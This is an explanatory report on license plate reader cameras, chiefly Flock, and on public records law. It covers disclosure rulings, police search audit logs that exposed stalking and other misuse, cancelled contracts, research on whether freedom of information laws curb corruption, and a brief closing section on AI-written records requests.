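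The law relies heavily on agencies to report on themselves. They conduct their own annual audits, and the Washington State Attorney General's Office says it hasn't independently verified their certifications of compliance. Legislators also loosened the original bill, which would have required deletion after 72 hours and limited use in criminal investigations to felonies, according to Goldstein-Street's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). More than 80 mayors signed a letter asking for gross misdemeanors to be included, according to *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026) by AWC, the cities' association. The ACLU's Washington branch, which had led the campaign for a law, said the final version didn't meaningfully protect privacy.

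### One minute at an intersection, ten days of one car

Kentucky's decision was less sweeping. Cameron Stewart asked the Lexington police for the images taken at one intersection during a single minute, and for every image of a particular plate over ten days. The police refused both requests. The state's attorney general, who reviews such refusals, decided in *26-ORD-051* (2026) that the police could withhold the images of the particular plate but had broken the law by refusing to release those from the intersection.

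The decision weighs drivers' privacy against the public's interest in knowing whether an agency does its job properly. It finds that a driver has only a small privacy interest in being seen at one moment on a public road, and that the images revealed little about police conduct because police had never used them. The police had the burden of proof, and they identified no specific harm to privacy from releasing one minute of images from the intersection. But ten days of images of one car would have let Stewart, the requester, document all of someone's recorded movements. The police had offered to release those images if he could prove that he owned the car.

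This is a sensible distinction, because a stalker usually wants to follow a car, while someone studying the cameras can ask about a place. But one minute of images from a camera outside a clinic could still identify everyone who drove up, and a persistent requester could combine many short requests. The decision also gives little weight to images that police never searched. Those were the images that bothered Rodriguez, who objected to police recording people they didn't suspect of anything.

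### States that have closed plate data

Several legislatures have instead exempted plate data in advance. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Use and Disclosure of Automated License Plate Recognition System Data* (2024) describes the Kansas exemption and names Florida, Georgia, Maryland and Tennessee as states with similar ones. EFF also lists Illinois, Oklahoma and Washington. In April 2026, it was opposing bills in Arizona and Connecticut.

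| State | What the public can't request |
|---|---|
| Florida | Plate reader images and data |
| Georgia | Data that plate readers capture and anything derived from it; obtaining police plate data for other purposes is also a crime |
| Illinois | Data held by the State Police, and analyses of it |
| Kansas | Captured data and the locations of plate reader systems |
| Maryland | Information that plate readers gather |
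| Oklahoma | Data from a programme that looks for uninsured vehicles |
| Tennessee | Plate reader data |
| Washington | Plate reader data, except for research without identities |

EFF agrees that nobody should be able to get records of everyone else's movements. But it objects that broad exemptions can also hide how many plates an agency scans, how few match a hotlist, how often the system errs, and who shares the data. EFF and others have used such records to persuade cities to reject or end camera contracts. EFF also warns that Washington's exception for research may not cover journalists and activists.

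EFF wants agencies and courts to weigh privacy against transparency in each case, give people their own records, and disclose the times and places of scans without the plates. The ACLU of Georgia prefers a fixed rule that exempts records with plate numbers or identifying vehicle features but keeps audit and use logs open. The public might see similar records under either plan, but case-by-case weighing works only if the law has a privacy exemption that fits, and neither Neidzwski nor Wilson found one in Washington's law. A fixed rule is safer for drivers, though it would also have blocked Leighty's request about the detainee transport.

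### Why the cameras went off

The plate reader shutdowns in Washington State are the best evidence of whether making raw images public restrained the police. The table combines local reporting with the state's register of plate reader systems.

| Agency | Cameras off | Main reason reported | By late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanwood | May 2025 | Records request | Had announced a restart in April; not registered |
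| Sedro-Woolley | Before the November 2025 ruling | Records dispute | Registered |
| Redmond | By early November 2025 | Fear of federal immigration access | Not registered |
| Lynnwood | By early November 2025 | Privacy and public trust | Not registered |
| Skamania County | November 2025 | Skagit ruling | Not registered |
| College Place | November 2025 | Waiting for the new law | Registered |
| Everett | February 2026 | Snohomish ruling | Restarted in April; registered |
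| Spokane and Pierce counties | After the March 2026 law | Limits and penalties in the law | Not registered |

The clearest evidence that the threat of access mattered comes from Everett. After reports in late 2025 that federal agencies had searched local networks, the city restricted which agencies could see its data but kept its cameras running. It switched them off within two days of the ruling and back on eight days after the exemption took effect, so the ruling stopped a large network for about six weeks. But Everett cited drivers' privacy as its reason. About three dozen agencies had released images to Rodriguez, yet none of the shutdowns in the table followed a discovery in the images. The pressure on the police came from the risk to drivers and ended when the legislature removed that risk.

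The lawsuits also put financial pressure on cities. Rodriguez asked for up to $100 per record for each day that Sedro-Woolley failed to comply. If a court had awarded the maximum and counted every image separately, withholding 100 images for 30 days would have cost the city $300,000, more than three times Stanwood's $92,000 Flock contract. The actual sums could be much smaller. Everett settled with Rodriguez for $25,000, according to The Daily Herald's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026). Flock's chief legal officer told Gaitán that such lawsuits were about making money from "bogus" requests. Whatever the motive, a city can face these costs even if nobody looks at the images, so this pressure differs from the public scrutiny that Brin had in mind.

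Fear of immigration enforcement was a separate reason for pausing the cameras. In October 2025 the University of Washington Center for Human Rights reported that at least eight local agencies appeared to have shared their Flock networks directly with the Border Patrol. It also found that the Border Patrol had apparent "back door" access to data from at least ten agencies that hadn't explicitly agreed to share it (UWCHR, 2025). Gaitán dates the pauses in Redmond and Lynnwood to the end of October, before the Skagit ruling, although GeekWire places them after it. GeekWire reports that Redmond acted after immigration agents arrested seven people, which raised concerns that the agents had used the city's data. Michigan Public (2026) describes residents of cities across the country campaigning against the cameras for similar reasons, so this fear didn't depend on Washington's rulings.

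Public records laws also contributed to that fear, but through different records. UWCHR based its findings on records from 31 agencies, and those records showed who had access to the networks rather than where drivers had been. Everett and Sedro-Woolley had registered their cameras by late August, but Redmond and Lynnwood had not. Shutdowns over federal access may last longer than those over public requests, but there are too few cases to be sure, and Skamania County hadn't registered either.

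The new law, the most substantial constraint to result from these events, had several causes. A bill to limit plate readers had failed in 2019, and talks on the new one began before UWCHR published its report, according to The Daily Herald. AWC cites both federal access and the burden of records requests as reasons for the bill. Police wanted the records exemption, which gave them a reason to accept a bill that also restricted them. Rodriguez's requests may therefore have helped pass the limits on police, though legislators might have adopted those limits because of immigration concerns alone.

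Some sheriffs found the limits too strict. Spokane County's sheriff switched off the cameras because deputies could face criminal charges, and Pierce County's sheriff said that officers couldn't turn off in-car readers near protected places, according to KIRO 7's *Stanwood reactivates Flock cameras*. Other agencies kept using their cameras, and by late August 58 had registered, including five of the eight that UWCHR had found sharing data directly with the Border Patrol. The law now forbids such direct sharing, and any that continues should appear in their audit logs.

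## Do published records of police searches expose abuse?

An audit log covers only the cars that someone searched for, so releasing one exposes far fewer drivers than releasing camera images. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, describes two logs that Flock gives each police agency. The Organization Audit lists searches by the agency's own staff, and the Network Audit lists searches of its cameras by outsiders. Each entry contains the user's name and agency, the date, the period searched, the full or partial plate, any filters such as the make of car, the number of camera networks searched, the reason the user typed, and any case number. Neither log includes results, so an entry shows that an officer looked for a car but not where the car had been.

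Officers often search thousands of agencies' cameras at once, and the search then appears in the Network Audit log of each agency it reached. Van Pelt, who created HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that collects these logs, estimates in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* that even a small town on the nationwide network gets about 150,000 entries a week. Requesters therefore need logs from only a few agencies to learn what police across the country are searching for. An agency that refuses every request can't keep its searches secret if other agencies release their logs.

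The University of Washington researchers asked 48 agencies for their logs and sharing settings, and based their conclusions on records from 31. Some records officers had never had such a request and didn't seem to know how to open the logs. Five cities argued that their Network Audits weren't public records because the police had never reviewed them. Yet van Pelt describes police chiefs across the country assuring city councils that they would audit the logs regularly. Few departments could do this by hand. At ten seconds per entry, reviewing one week's log of 150,000 entries would take about 417 hours, or the full-time work of more than ten people.

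### What officers gave as their reasons

EFF used records requests to collect more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025, then looked for keywords in the reasons officers gave. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests, including at least 38 by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma. In Tempe, Arizona, officers cited one of the nationwide "No Kings" protests of 2025 and apparently searched for any red vehicle on the road at a certain time. Other searches concerned threats to protesters, and some may have concerned real crimes that officers did not name.

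Even a thousand of these searches would be less than 0.01% of the 12 million total. But EFF could find only those where the officer wrote "protest" or something similar. In about 20% of all entries, or roughly 2.4 million, officers gave a vague reason such as "investigation" or "query".

EFF also found from the logs that more than 80 agencies had used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in hundreds of searches, many of which mentioned no crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, did so six times while using Flock's convoy search, which finds vehicles that travel together. Thousands of other agencies had these entries in their own logs, and none appears to have objected.

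When EFF asked some of the departments about the searches, several promised to choose their words more carefully. Sacramento police reminded staff to be mindful of how they record their reasons. A police representative in Irvine, California, suggested using a case number or a different term. Fairfax County, Virginia, defended more than 150 of its searches, saying that detectives had to use other agencies' names for cases. None of these departments promised to run fewer searches. Such publicity could make future logs less useful, because an officer who wants to avoid embarrassment can type "investigation".

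Some agencies defended uses that residents might not have expected. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, over half of all their searches between January 2025 and March 2026. EFF reports that the school district stood by the practice. Officers at 26 agencies ran searches because of noise complaints. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, agreed to change how they document their own school searches after EFF contacted them about the searches.

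The best-known entry comes from the log of Prosser, a small city in Washington State, which protects the right to abortion. On 9 May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched Prosser's cameras, among many others, and gave the reason "had an abortion, search for female." The woman had ended her own pregnancy, and later reporting found that law enforcement had considered charging her. Prosser's residents could see how their cameras had been used only because the officer gave the real reason and the city released its log.

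### Searches that cities thought they had prevented

Logs can also show whether a city's limits on sharing work, even if no one enters an incriminating reason for a search. In Palo Alto, California, state law and the city's own policy barred the police from sharing license plate data with agencies in other states. At a meeting on 10 March 2026, a council member credited the city's "hard work and paranoia" with keeping outsiders from using its data. A local newspaper requested the logs the same day. They showed that hundreds of agencies from nearly every state had searched the city's camera data between July 2023 and October 2024, according to The Almanac (2026).

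The police chief said the department hadn't known about Flock's nationwide search feature until December 2025. He also said none of the outside searches had matched a car in Palo Alto's data, so no images had left the city. If so, the logs showed that a rule had been broken, but not that the searches had harmed any driver. The police had also redacted the reason for every search, so residents had to rely on the chief's statement that none seemed to concern immigration or abortion. The city's auditor couldn't settle the matter because the consulting firm that runs the auditor's office also had Flock as a client.

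Similar findings led to different outcomes in neighbouring cities. Palo Alto kept its cameras and began publishing redacted logs every month. Mountain View shut its cameras down and ended its contract after a newspaper reported that hundreds of agencies had searched its data. East Palo Alto's council couldn't agree on whether to leave Flock, so the city's three-year contract stayed in force.

In Washington State, the logs included searches on behalf of immigration agents. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE" (US Immigration and Customs Enforcement). The University of Washington Center for Human Rights says this almost certainly broke a state law against using local resources for civil immigration enforcement. Its researchers also found that the sharing settings didn't match the searches. Police in Renton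 had a list of 91 organizations that shared cameras with them, but their log included searches across as many as 6,511 networks. The researchers couldn't determine who had access to what, and suspected the police might not know either.

### 179 searches in Milwaukee

A Milwaukee driver looked up his license plate on HaveIBeenFlocked.com and found that a police officer, Josue Ayala, had searched for it many times. After he complained to the police, they suspended Ayala and opened a criminal investigation in December 2025, according to the Milwaukee Police Department's *Milwaukee Police Officer Charged with Misconduct for Misuse of Flock Technology* (2026).

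Detectives checked Ayala's searches from 26 March to 26 May 2025. According to the criminal complaint, which van Pelt quotes at length in *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Ayala searched for the driver's plate 55 times and a second person's plate 124 times, an average of nearly three searches a day. He was on duty for all of them, and each time he gave the reason as "investigation".

Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), citing the complaint, reports that the two people had once dated and that the second then began a relationship with Ayala. Ayala was therefore tracking his girlfriend and, less often, her former partner. Some news reports reverse the two figures.

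Prosecutors charged Ayala on 24 February 2026 with attempted misconduct in public office, a misdemeanour, in a deal that required him to resign. He resigned on 4 March and pleaded guilty on 11 June, and a court commissioner granted two restraining orders against him, according to FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse, former Milwaukee police officer pleads guilty* (2026). On 15 July a judge sentenced him to a year's probation and a $500 fine. The maximum was nine months in jail and a $10,000 fine.

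The department also made every user reapply for access, and the police chief said that officers in routine or administrative jobs would have to explain why they needed the system. The city's Fire and Police Commission will check random samples of searches, according to FOX6 News' *Flock search misuse* (2026). A Milwaukee detective has since been accused of misusing the system too.

This is unusually clear evidence that public access can constrain police. The charging documents credit the website, and the department hadn't found the misuse itself. An auditor might have mistaken 55 searches for one car for diligent police work, but the driver knew enough to tell that something was wrong. The discovery still depended on luck, because some agency had to release a log with both his plate and the officer's name, and he had to hear about the website.

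### How often do public logs catch officers?

In August 2026, a Washington Post investigation found that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers of misusing license plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had spied on current or former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Flock has 140,000 active users, so the 46 known cases on its system come to about one user in 3,000. The true rate must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

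The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) gives a longer list of about 90 cases. The institute, a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, found that most cases came to light when victims complained to the police, usually about stalking more generally.

Public search logs led to the discovery in at least five of the listed cases. The victims in Milwaukee and in Stow, Massachusetts, used HaveIBeenFlocked.com. The woman in Stow said she had changed her identity to escape the officer. In the other three cases, one in Indiana and two in Florida, reporters noticed suspicious patterns in the logs.

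Internal audits caught at least 12 of the listed officers and other employees. The list attributes six cases to audits, and Flock's audit software also caught three people in Savannah and three deputies in Bibb County, both in Georgia. Bibb County's sheriff credited a tool called Audit Assistance, according to Kantra (2026), in *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*. The tool scans for signs of misuse, such as repeated searches for the same vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. Flock introduced it as an optional feature in April 2026, and most of the 12 cases emerged after that.

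Software inside a police department can therefore catch more stalkers than public logs do, provided the department turns it on and acts on the results. Public logs are still valuable when the department won't do this or when the suspect runs the department. The Georgia police chief who searched for his ex-partner and her daughter some 600 times had admitted to looking once. A judge denied the woman a restraining order because she couldn't prove the abuse was continuing. She later checked the website and found hundreds of searches over 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes her asking, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Authorities arrested the chief in November 2025, but he died before trial.

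The institute says that nearly all the officers on its list lost their jobs and faced criminal charges. This probably overstates how often police punish misuse, because the list draws largely on news reports, and quiet warnings rarely make the news. Exposure can also fail where the law is weak. In Jerome County, Idaho, a sheriff used plate readers to search for his wife's car hundreds of times, and continued after a prosecutor complained to the state's attorney general. The attorney general brought no charges and said that Idaho law doesn't make misusing a plate reader a crime in itself. The sheriff left office two years early.

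### Millions of searched plates

The Milwaukee driver could look himself up because several police departments failed to redact license plates before releasing their search logs. Each log contained searches by thousands of other departments, so one clerk's error could expose investigations across the country. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that HaveIBeenFlocked.com made more than 2.3 million plates from these logs searchable, along with tens of millions of police searches.

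These records can harm people even though they contain no locations. Anyone who knows a neighbour's plate could find out that police had searched for it, and might mistake a victim or witness for a criminal. A suspect could learn that police were interested in their car, although logs usually become public some time after the search.

The reason box held much more sensitive material, because Flock set no limit on how much officers could enter. Van Pelt describes an entry from Houston that included a person's name, date of birth, phone number and criminal history, with only the plate redacted. Other officers pasted in entire documents, which exposed material such as a 157-page report on an active gang murder investigation. Thousands of agencies could see such entries before any member of the public asked for them. Van Pelt points out that Flock could have prevented much of this by limiting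 the length of entries.

Flock instead reduced what the logs contain. In December 2025 an executive told customers that Network Audits would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched for, vehicle descriptions or the reasons officers typed for their searches. The stated purpose was "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". Flock also suggested that agencies worried about records requests could temporarily switch from nationwide to statewide searching. Meanwhile, according to 404 Media, Flock threatened van Pelt by pressuring the site's web hosts, alleging that the site violated Flock's intellectual property and endangered officers. Van Pelt kept the site online.

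Removing plates from public copies would have protected the people police searched for, but Flock's change also withheld the information from the agencies that run the cameras. Under the new format, Prosser's log wouldn't have shown the Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion, and the ten other Washington agencies whose logs recorded Yakima County's "ICE" searches wouldn't have seen that reason. Reporters were still finding suspicious patterns in public logs in the summer of 2026, so Van Pelt was too pessimistic in predicting that future cases like Milwaukee's would almost certainly go unnoticed. But drivers can no longer check the logs for their plates.

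### Should searched plates be public?

Van Pelt argues that plates need to stay in the logs because repeated searches for one plate reveal stalking. Milwaukee police gave "investigation" as the reason for a search more than 1,000 times in 2025, so a log that listed only reasons would not have distinguished Ayala's 179 searches from hundreds of others. Even partial redaction can hide the scale of the problem. The Milwaukee driver thought Ayala had searched for him more than 100 times, and van Pelt attributes the difference from the official count of 55 to redactions in the public logs.

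Stanley and Marlow, policy specialists at the ACLU, would extend their organization's proposed exemption of plates from disclosure to these logs, but would publish officers' reasons and let people request data about their own vehicles. They worry that abusive partners, business rivals and busybodies could use a public database of plates. EFF would also release an officer's purpose and search terms but not the plate, because many people don't want the public to know that police are investigating them.

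Stanley and Marlow write that the website lets people find records of their "comings and goings", but as Van Pelt points out, audit logs record searches rather than sightings. EFF's concern still holds, because a police search can damage someone's reputation whether or not the log shows where they drove.

Letting people request their own records would protect other drivers, but van Pelt doubts it would work. A driver might have to ask 6,000 agencies every month and prove to each that the car was theirs. Stanley and Marlow would also require everyone who regularly drives a shared car to consent. This would stop an abuser from tracking a partner through records requests, but it could let an abusive police officer block a partner's request to see the officer's searches.

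Van Pelt also accuses both groups of inconsistency. Police and Flock say that photographing plates on public roads raises no privacy concerns, so van Pelt argues that they can't also call the same plates too sensitive to publish, and that if the logs are too private to release, the cameras shouldn't be collecting plates at all. This is a good argument against Flock and the police, but it is weaker against the ACLU and EFF, which oppose storing ordinary drivers' movements and can reasonably want to limit the harm while the cameras remain.

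The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both want the reasons for searches to be public, and van Pelt's site displays code numbers instead of plates. They mainly disagree about whether outsiders should be able to tell that an officer has searched for the same car repeatedly. A log can show repeated searches without printing the plate if it always gives a car the same code. Washington State's 2026 law leaves some room for this because it requires agencies to redact plates only partly.

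The information needed to expose abuse depends on the kind of abuse. Officers' stated reasons alone exposed the abortion search, the protest searches and the help for immigration agents, because the officers had written down what they were doing. Officers who stalk people tend to give a false or vague reason, so outsiders need to see repeated searches for the same car. Those are still only a lead, since detectives may have good grounds for searching for one car many times. Van Pelt concedes in *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* that misconduct is much easier to recognize in a log after someone has exposed it.

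### Cancelled contracts

The Institute for Justice (2026) recorded 284 decisions by local governments to cancel plate reader contracts or let them lapse between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. Its count leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. In February 2026, Michigan Public reported that at least 30 places had cancelled their contracts or switched off their Flock cameras since the start of 2025. The institute briefly explains each decision it recorded, and sorting these by the main reason gives roughly the following counts.

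| Main reason given | Cancellations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public opposition, privacy or trust | 126 | 45% |
| Who could access or share the data | 39 | 14% |
| Cost | 16 | 6% |
| Misuse or errors | 13 | 5% |
| State rules or loss of state funding | 11 | 4% |
| No clear reason | 77 | 27% |

The counts are approximate because many explanations include more than one reason and the database lists at least two places twice. Misuse is the main reason in only about one case in twenty, but this understates the influence of search logs. For example, the reason for Mountain View's cancellation is listed as "backlash", but that backlash followed a newspaper's report on who had searched the city's cameras. Residents who read about stalking or abortion searches elsewhere might also complain to their own council, which would then cite public opposition.

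A few entries show a more direct link. Bridgewater, Virginia, cancelled its Flock contract after the media revealed that police across the country had searched the small town's data millions of times. Five Wisconsin agencies left together after learning that their data had gone to other states. In Stow, a victim discovered an officer's searches on HaveIBeenFlocked.com. The police then filed a criminal complaint against the officer, and the chief later cancelled the town's contract because of misuse. Milwaukee County's board voted in October to remove Flock cameras from its parks, citing abuse nationwide.

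Other cancellations had little to do with search records. Several Florida counties canceled after the state revoked permits for cameras along its roads, and a Minnesota sheriff canceled after thieves took half the county's cameras. Some cancellations may lead to others. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the cameras had become "less useful" because other local governments had stopped using them.

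The campaign group Secure Justice counted 90 cancellations in August 2026, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot. Flock claims to gain ten new city partnerships for each non-renewal. At that ratio, 90 cancellations would mean 900 new partnerships in a month, which seems unlikely for a company with about 7,000 police agencies on its network. The ratio may cover a longer period, or it may leave out contracts that cities end early, which make up most of the institute's list. Flock could still be growing overall, since the institute's 284 cancellations equal about 4% of the agencies on Flock's network.

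Leaving Flock doesn't always end the surveillance. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other governments' cameras still operate inside the city. Breached.Company, a blog, notes that a new council or sheriff can bring cameras back, from Flock or from a competitor such as Axon. It contrasts cancellations with New Hampshire's law, which requires police to delete a plate's record within three minutes unless it matches an active investigation. Some councils have tried to prevent a return. Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon's cameras when it left Flock, and El Paso, Texas, now requires the council's approval for any new ones.

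### Flock's changes of August 2026

Flock announced new safeguards on 13 August 2026, nine days after the investigation into stalking by police was published. Audit Assistance will become mandatory for all police customers by 1 January 2027. If it detects abnormal searches, it will lock the user out until the agency has reviewed them, according to Fortune (2026). Officers will also have to enter a case code for every search. Flock had told the Post before the investigation was published that it would soon announce better tools to stop abuse. The timing suggests publicity affected the decision, though the cancelled contracts would also have given the company a commercial reason to act.

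The lockouts could stop a stalker within days instead of months. But they depend on the agency's own reviewers, as do many of the other changes, according to *Clocking Flock* in the trade journal Security Management. The Institute for Justice (2026) calls the package "window dressing" and cites its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, as evidence that understaffed auditors can't review searches effectively. The ACLU notes that case codes have been optional since July 2025 and that officers have easily got around earlier requirements to give a reason. It wants an independent evaluation of the new tools. Outsiders could do part of that evaluation by comparing the searches that Audit Assistance flags with the full logs, but they would need the names, plates and reasons that Flock removed in December 2025.

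## Do freedom of information laws and open data restrain officials?

License plate records have led to criminal charges and cancelled contracts, but such cases can't show how often public access changes what officials do, because requests that change nothing rarely make the news. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing governments before and after they adopted or strengthened freedom of information laws. They mostly study corruption, for which they have decades of court records and surveys.

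### Why more convictions can mean less corruption

*Sunshine as disinfectant* (Cordis and Warren, 2014) studied US states that replaced a weak FOI law with a strong one. Corruption convictions of state and local officials roughly doubled after the change, then declined over the following years. Cordis and Warren conclude that the stronger laws made corrupt acts easier to detect, and that officials responded by committing about 20% fewer of them.

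The number of convictions depends on how many corrupt acts officials commit and how many are discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials commit 100 corrupt acts a year and 10% of them end in a conviction. If a stronger law doubles that share, convictions rise from 10 to 20, although officials are behaving no worse. If officials then notice the risk and commit only 80 acts, convictions fall to 16.

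| Period | Corrupt acts | Share detected | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the weak law | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Soon after the strong law | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Years later, if officials are deterred | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| Years later, if officials hide their acts better | 100 | 16% | 16 |

Comparing only the 10 convictions at the start with the 16 at the end would suggest that the law had made officials more corrupt, even if corruption had fallen by a fifth. But convictions would also fall to 16 if officials became better at hiding corruption, so conviction counts alone can't show whether the law deterred it.

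Cordis and Warren have evidence that the laws mattered. Convictions of federal officials, whom the state laws don't cover, showed no similar change, so a general crackdown by prosecutors is an unlikely explanation. The changes were also larger in states with more intense media coverage and in states whose laws imposed strong liabilities on officials who broke them.

The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is Sunlight Really a Good Disinfectant?* notes that the rise in convictions is only weakly statistically significant. It also warns that a scandal may prompt a state to strengthen its law. Because prosecutions take time, the officials involved might be convicted a few years later whether or not the law changed. The comparison with federal officials doesn't rule out this explanation, since a scandal in a state government wouldn't usually raise federal officials' conviction rates.

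### Perceived corruption after countries adopt FOI laws

Studies that compare countries usually measure perceived corruption, using indexes that draw on surveys of business people and experts. Costa (2013), in *Do Freedom of Information Laws Decrease Corruption?*, found that perceived corruption rose in the first few years after countries adopted FOI laws, and found no significant fall in the long term.

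Better detection could explain the rise in perceived corruption, since people who read more about bribery will think there is more of it. If so, the rise should be concentrated in countries where journalists can publish what they find, and should fade as officials adjust. Costa found the rise in countries with a free press. Vadlamannati and Cooray, in *Transparency pays?*, examined 132 countries between 1990 and 2011 and found a similar increase, especially where the media were freer, campaign groups were active and political parties competed. They also found that perceived corruption tended to decline the longer a law had been in force.

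The idea that FOI laws help detect corruption therefore fits the pattern well, but so does the possibility that scandals uncovered by a free press lead to the laws. Vadlamannati and Cooray used statistical methods meant to address this reverse causation. The country studies give better evidence that FOI laws expose corruption than that they reduce it, since Costa found no long-term improvement and perceptions of corruption can change without any change in officials' behaviour.

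### What 56 studies add up to

Chen and Ganapati's *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* combined 450 estimates from 56 studies. Of these, 349 linked greater transparency to less corruption, 44 linked it to more, and 57 showed no significant relationship. The average correlation was −0.022, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Transparency and corruption therefore shared about 0.05% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation.

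Chen and Ganapati interpret their result as a 2.2% fall in corruption when transparency doubles, but a correlation can't be converted into a percentage change like that. Costa's study has 42% of the weight in their average, and without it the correlation is −0.048, which is still small. Chen and Ganapati also record Cordis and Warren's result as strong evidence that transparency increases corruption, apparently because they treat convictions as a measure of how much corruption there is.

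The studies also differ so much that their average does little to predict the effect of any one law. Chen and Ganapati found stronger effects for fiscal transparency, such as published budgets and spending, than for FOI laws, although the estimate is imprecise. Spending records are relatively easy to check because outsiders can compare what different offices paid for the same thing. In Buenos Aires, the prices that public hospitals paid for standard supplies fell by 15% after the government began circulating price information during an anti-corruption crackdown.

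Electronic transparency, the use of online government to inform the public, also had a stronger effect than FOI laws. It is broader than open government data, which means records that public bodies publish for anyone to reuse. The researcher Maria Žuffová tested open data and FOI laws directly by comparing countries, and found a link with lower corruption only where media freedom was also strongly protected, according to the National Freedom of Information Coalition's *Strong FOI laws aren't enough to fight corruption, study says*.

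Local journalism may also affect whether officials follow public records laws. Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier (2025) found that compliance was worse in US states with fewer newspapers for their size and in states with financially weak press associations. Other differences between states could explain part of this. But a newspaper can report on a refusal and sue over it, and few individual requesters can afford to sue.

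### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's audits of municipalities were much closer to an experiment, because the federal government chose which ones to audit by public lottery. Starting in 2003, it audited how they had spent federal money, sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check accounts, inspect construction work and confirm that services existed. It then published the reports online and sent them to bodies that could take action. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

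Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities facing their first audit with those already audited in the past. Because a lottery selected both groups for audit, any difference between them probably resulted from the earlier audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and they were 20% more likely to face later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction. Mayors also learned from one another. Where there were local media, an additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%.

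Avis and colleagues estimate that the programme saved about R$567,000 a year per municipality. Auditors found that 30% of the funds they examined had been diverted. At that rate, the average municipality would lose R$4.5 million of its annual transfers, so the saving was about an eighth of the losses. The audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement that didn't involve corruption. Avis and colleagues also found no signs that mayors had learned to hide corruption better, which conviction counts can't rule out.

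The lottery shows the effect of the whole programme, but not how much of the fall in corruption came from publishing the reports. To separate the causes, Avis and colleagues modelled how mayors respond to the risks of losing an election and of being punished in other ways. They attribute 72% of the fall to the legal penalties for being caught. In the model, raising those penalties by 10% cuts corruption by about 9.8%, while telling every municipality about its neighbours' audits has only a modest effect, partly because some mayors would learn that audits were rarer than they had feared.

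These figures depend on the model, but they fit the earlier argument that a discovery restrains officials only if someone can punish them. The auditors also chose the municipality and the projects at random, rather than relying on a member of the public to guess which file to request. They could compare the paperwork with the building the money was supposed to have paid for.

### Who files the requests

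The US Congress expected journalists to be among the main users of the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Kwoka (2015), in *FOIA, Inc*, cites a 2006 study of a month's requests to 17 federal departments and agencies, in which journalists had filed only 6%. At some regulators, most requests come from businesses. In 2013 they filed 69% of requests to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 79% of those to the Environmental Protection Agency and about three-quarters of those to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Kwoka (2016), in *Inside FOIA, Inc.*

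Many of these businesses wanted information about competitors or about companies their clients might buy. Others resold what they received. One charged $997 a year for access to FDA inspection forms, according to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review each other's work. The public paid for most of this, since the FDA spent $33.6 million handling requests in 2013 and recovered only $328,438, about 1% of the cost, from commercial requesters. Similarly, when Minneapolis opened its license plate data, the most frequent requester was a repossession agent.

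Individuals seeking their own files are another large group. Kwoka (2022) estimates that people requesting their own immigration records account for about 54% of all federal requests. Such a file can be very important to someone facing deportation, but it usually doesn't show how an agency treats other people. The news media make a larger share of requests at some security agencies, such as the Secret Service (21%) and the Transportation Security Administration (13%).

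Even a small share of requests can produce a lot of scrutiny. Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Office of Information Policy's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. If journalists still filed 6% of them, they filed about 100,000. One newspaper's request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had searched Palo Alto's cameras. The greater problem with commercial requests is that they compete with journalists' requests for the same staff.

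Kwoka proposes that agencies publish the records people routinely request. The Environmental Protection Agency has built a website that lets anyone look up a property's environmental records, the subject of about 80% of its requests. Publishing records in advance works less well when someone has to check each one for confidential material. The FDA's inspection forms need such a check, and requesters ask for at most about a third of them, so publishing them all would take more work than answering requests. Police search logs have the same problem because someone has to remove license plate numbers and personal details first.

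### Requests written with AI

AI has made freedom of information (FOI) requests easier to write, which may help ordinary people but may also slow down the offices that answer them. British central government received 94,526 FOI requests in 2025, up 14% from 2024 and the most since monitoring began in 2005 (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). In *Asking for more*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports a 21% rise at the main government departments and thinks AI was probably one of the causes.

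Britain's information regulator also thinks AI may explain the increase. Officials have told it that AI-written requests can be very long, repetitive and unclear about what information the person wants, according to its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests* says that AI can help people write clear, focused requests, but can also make up information that wastes officials' time.

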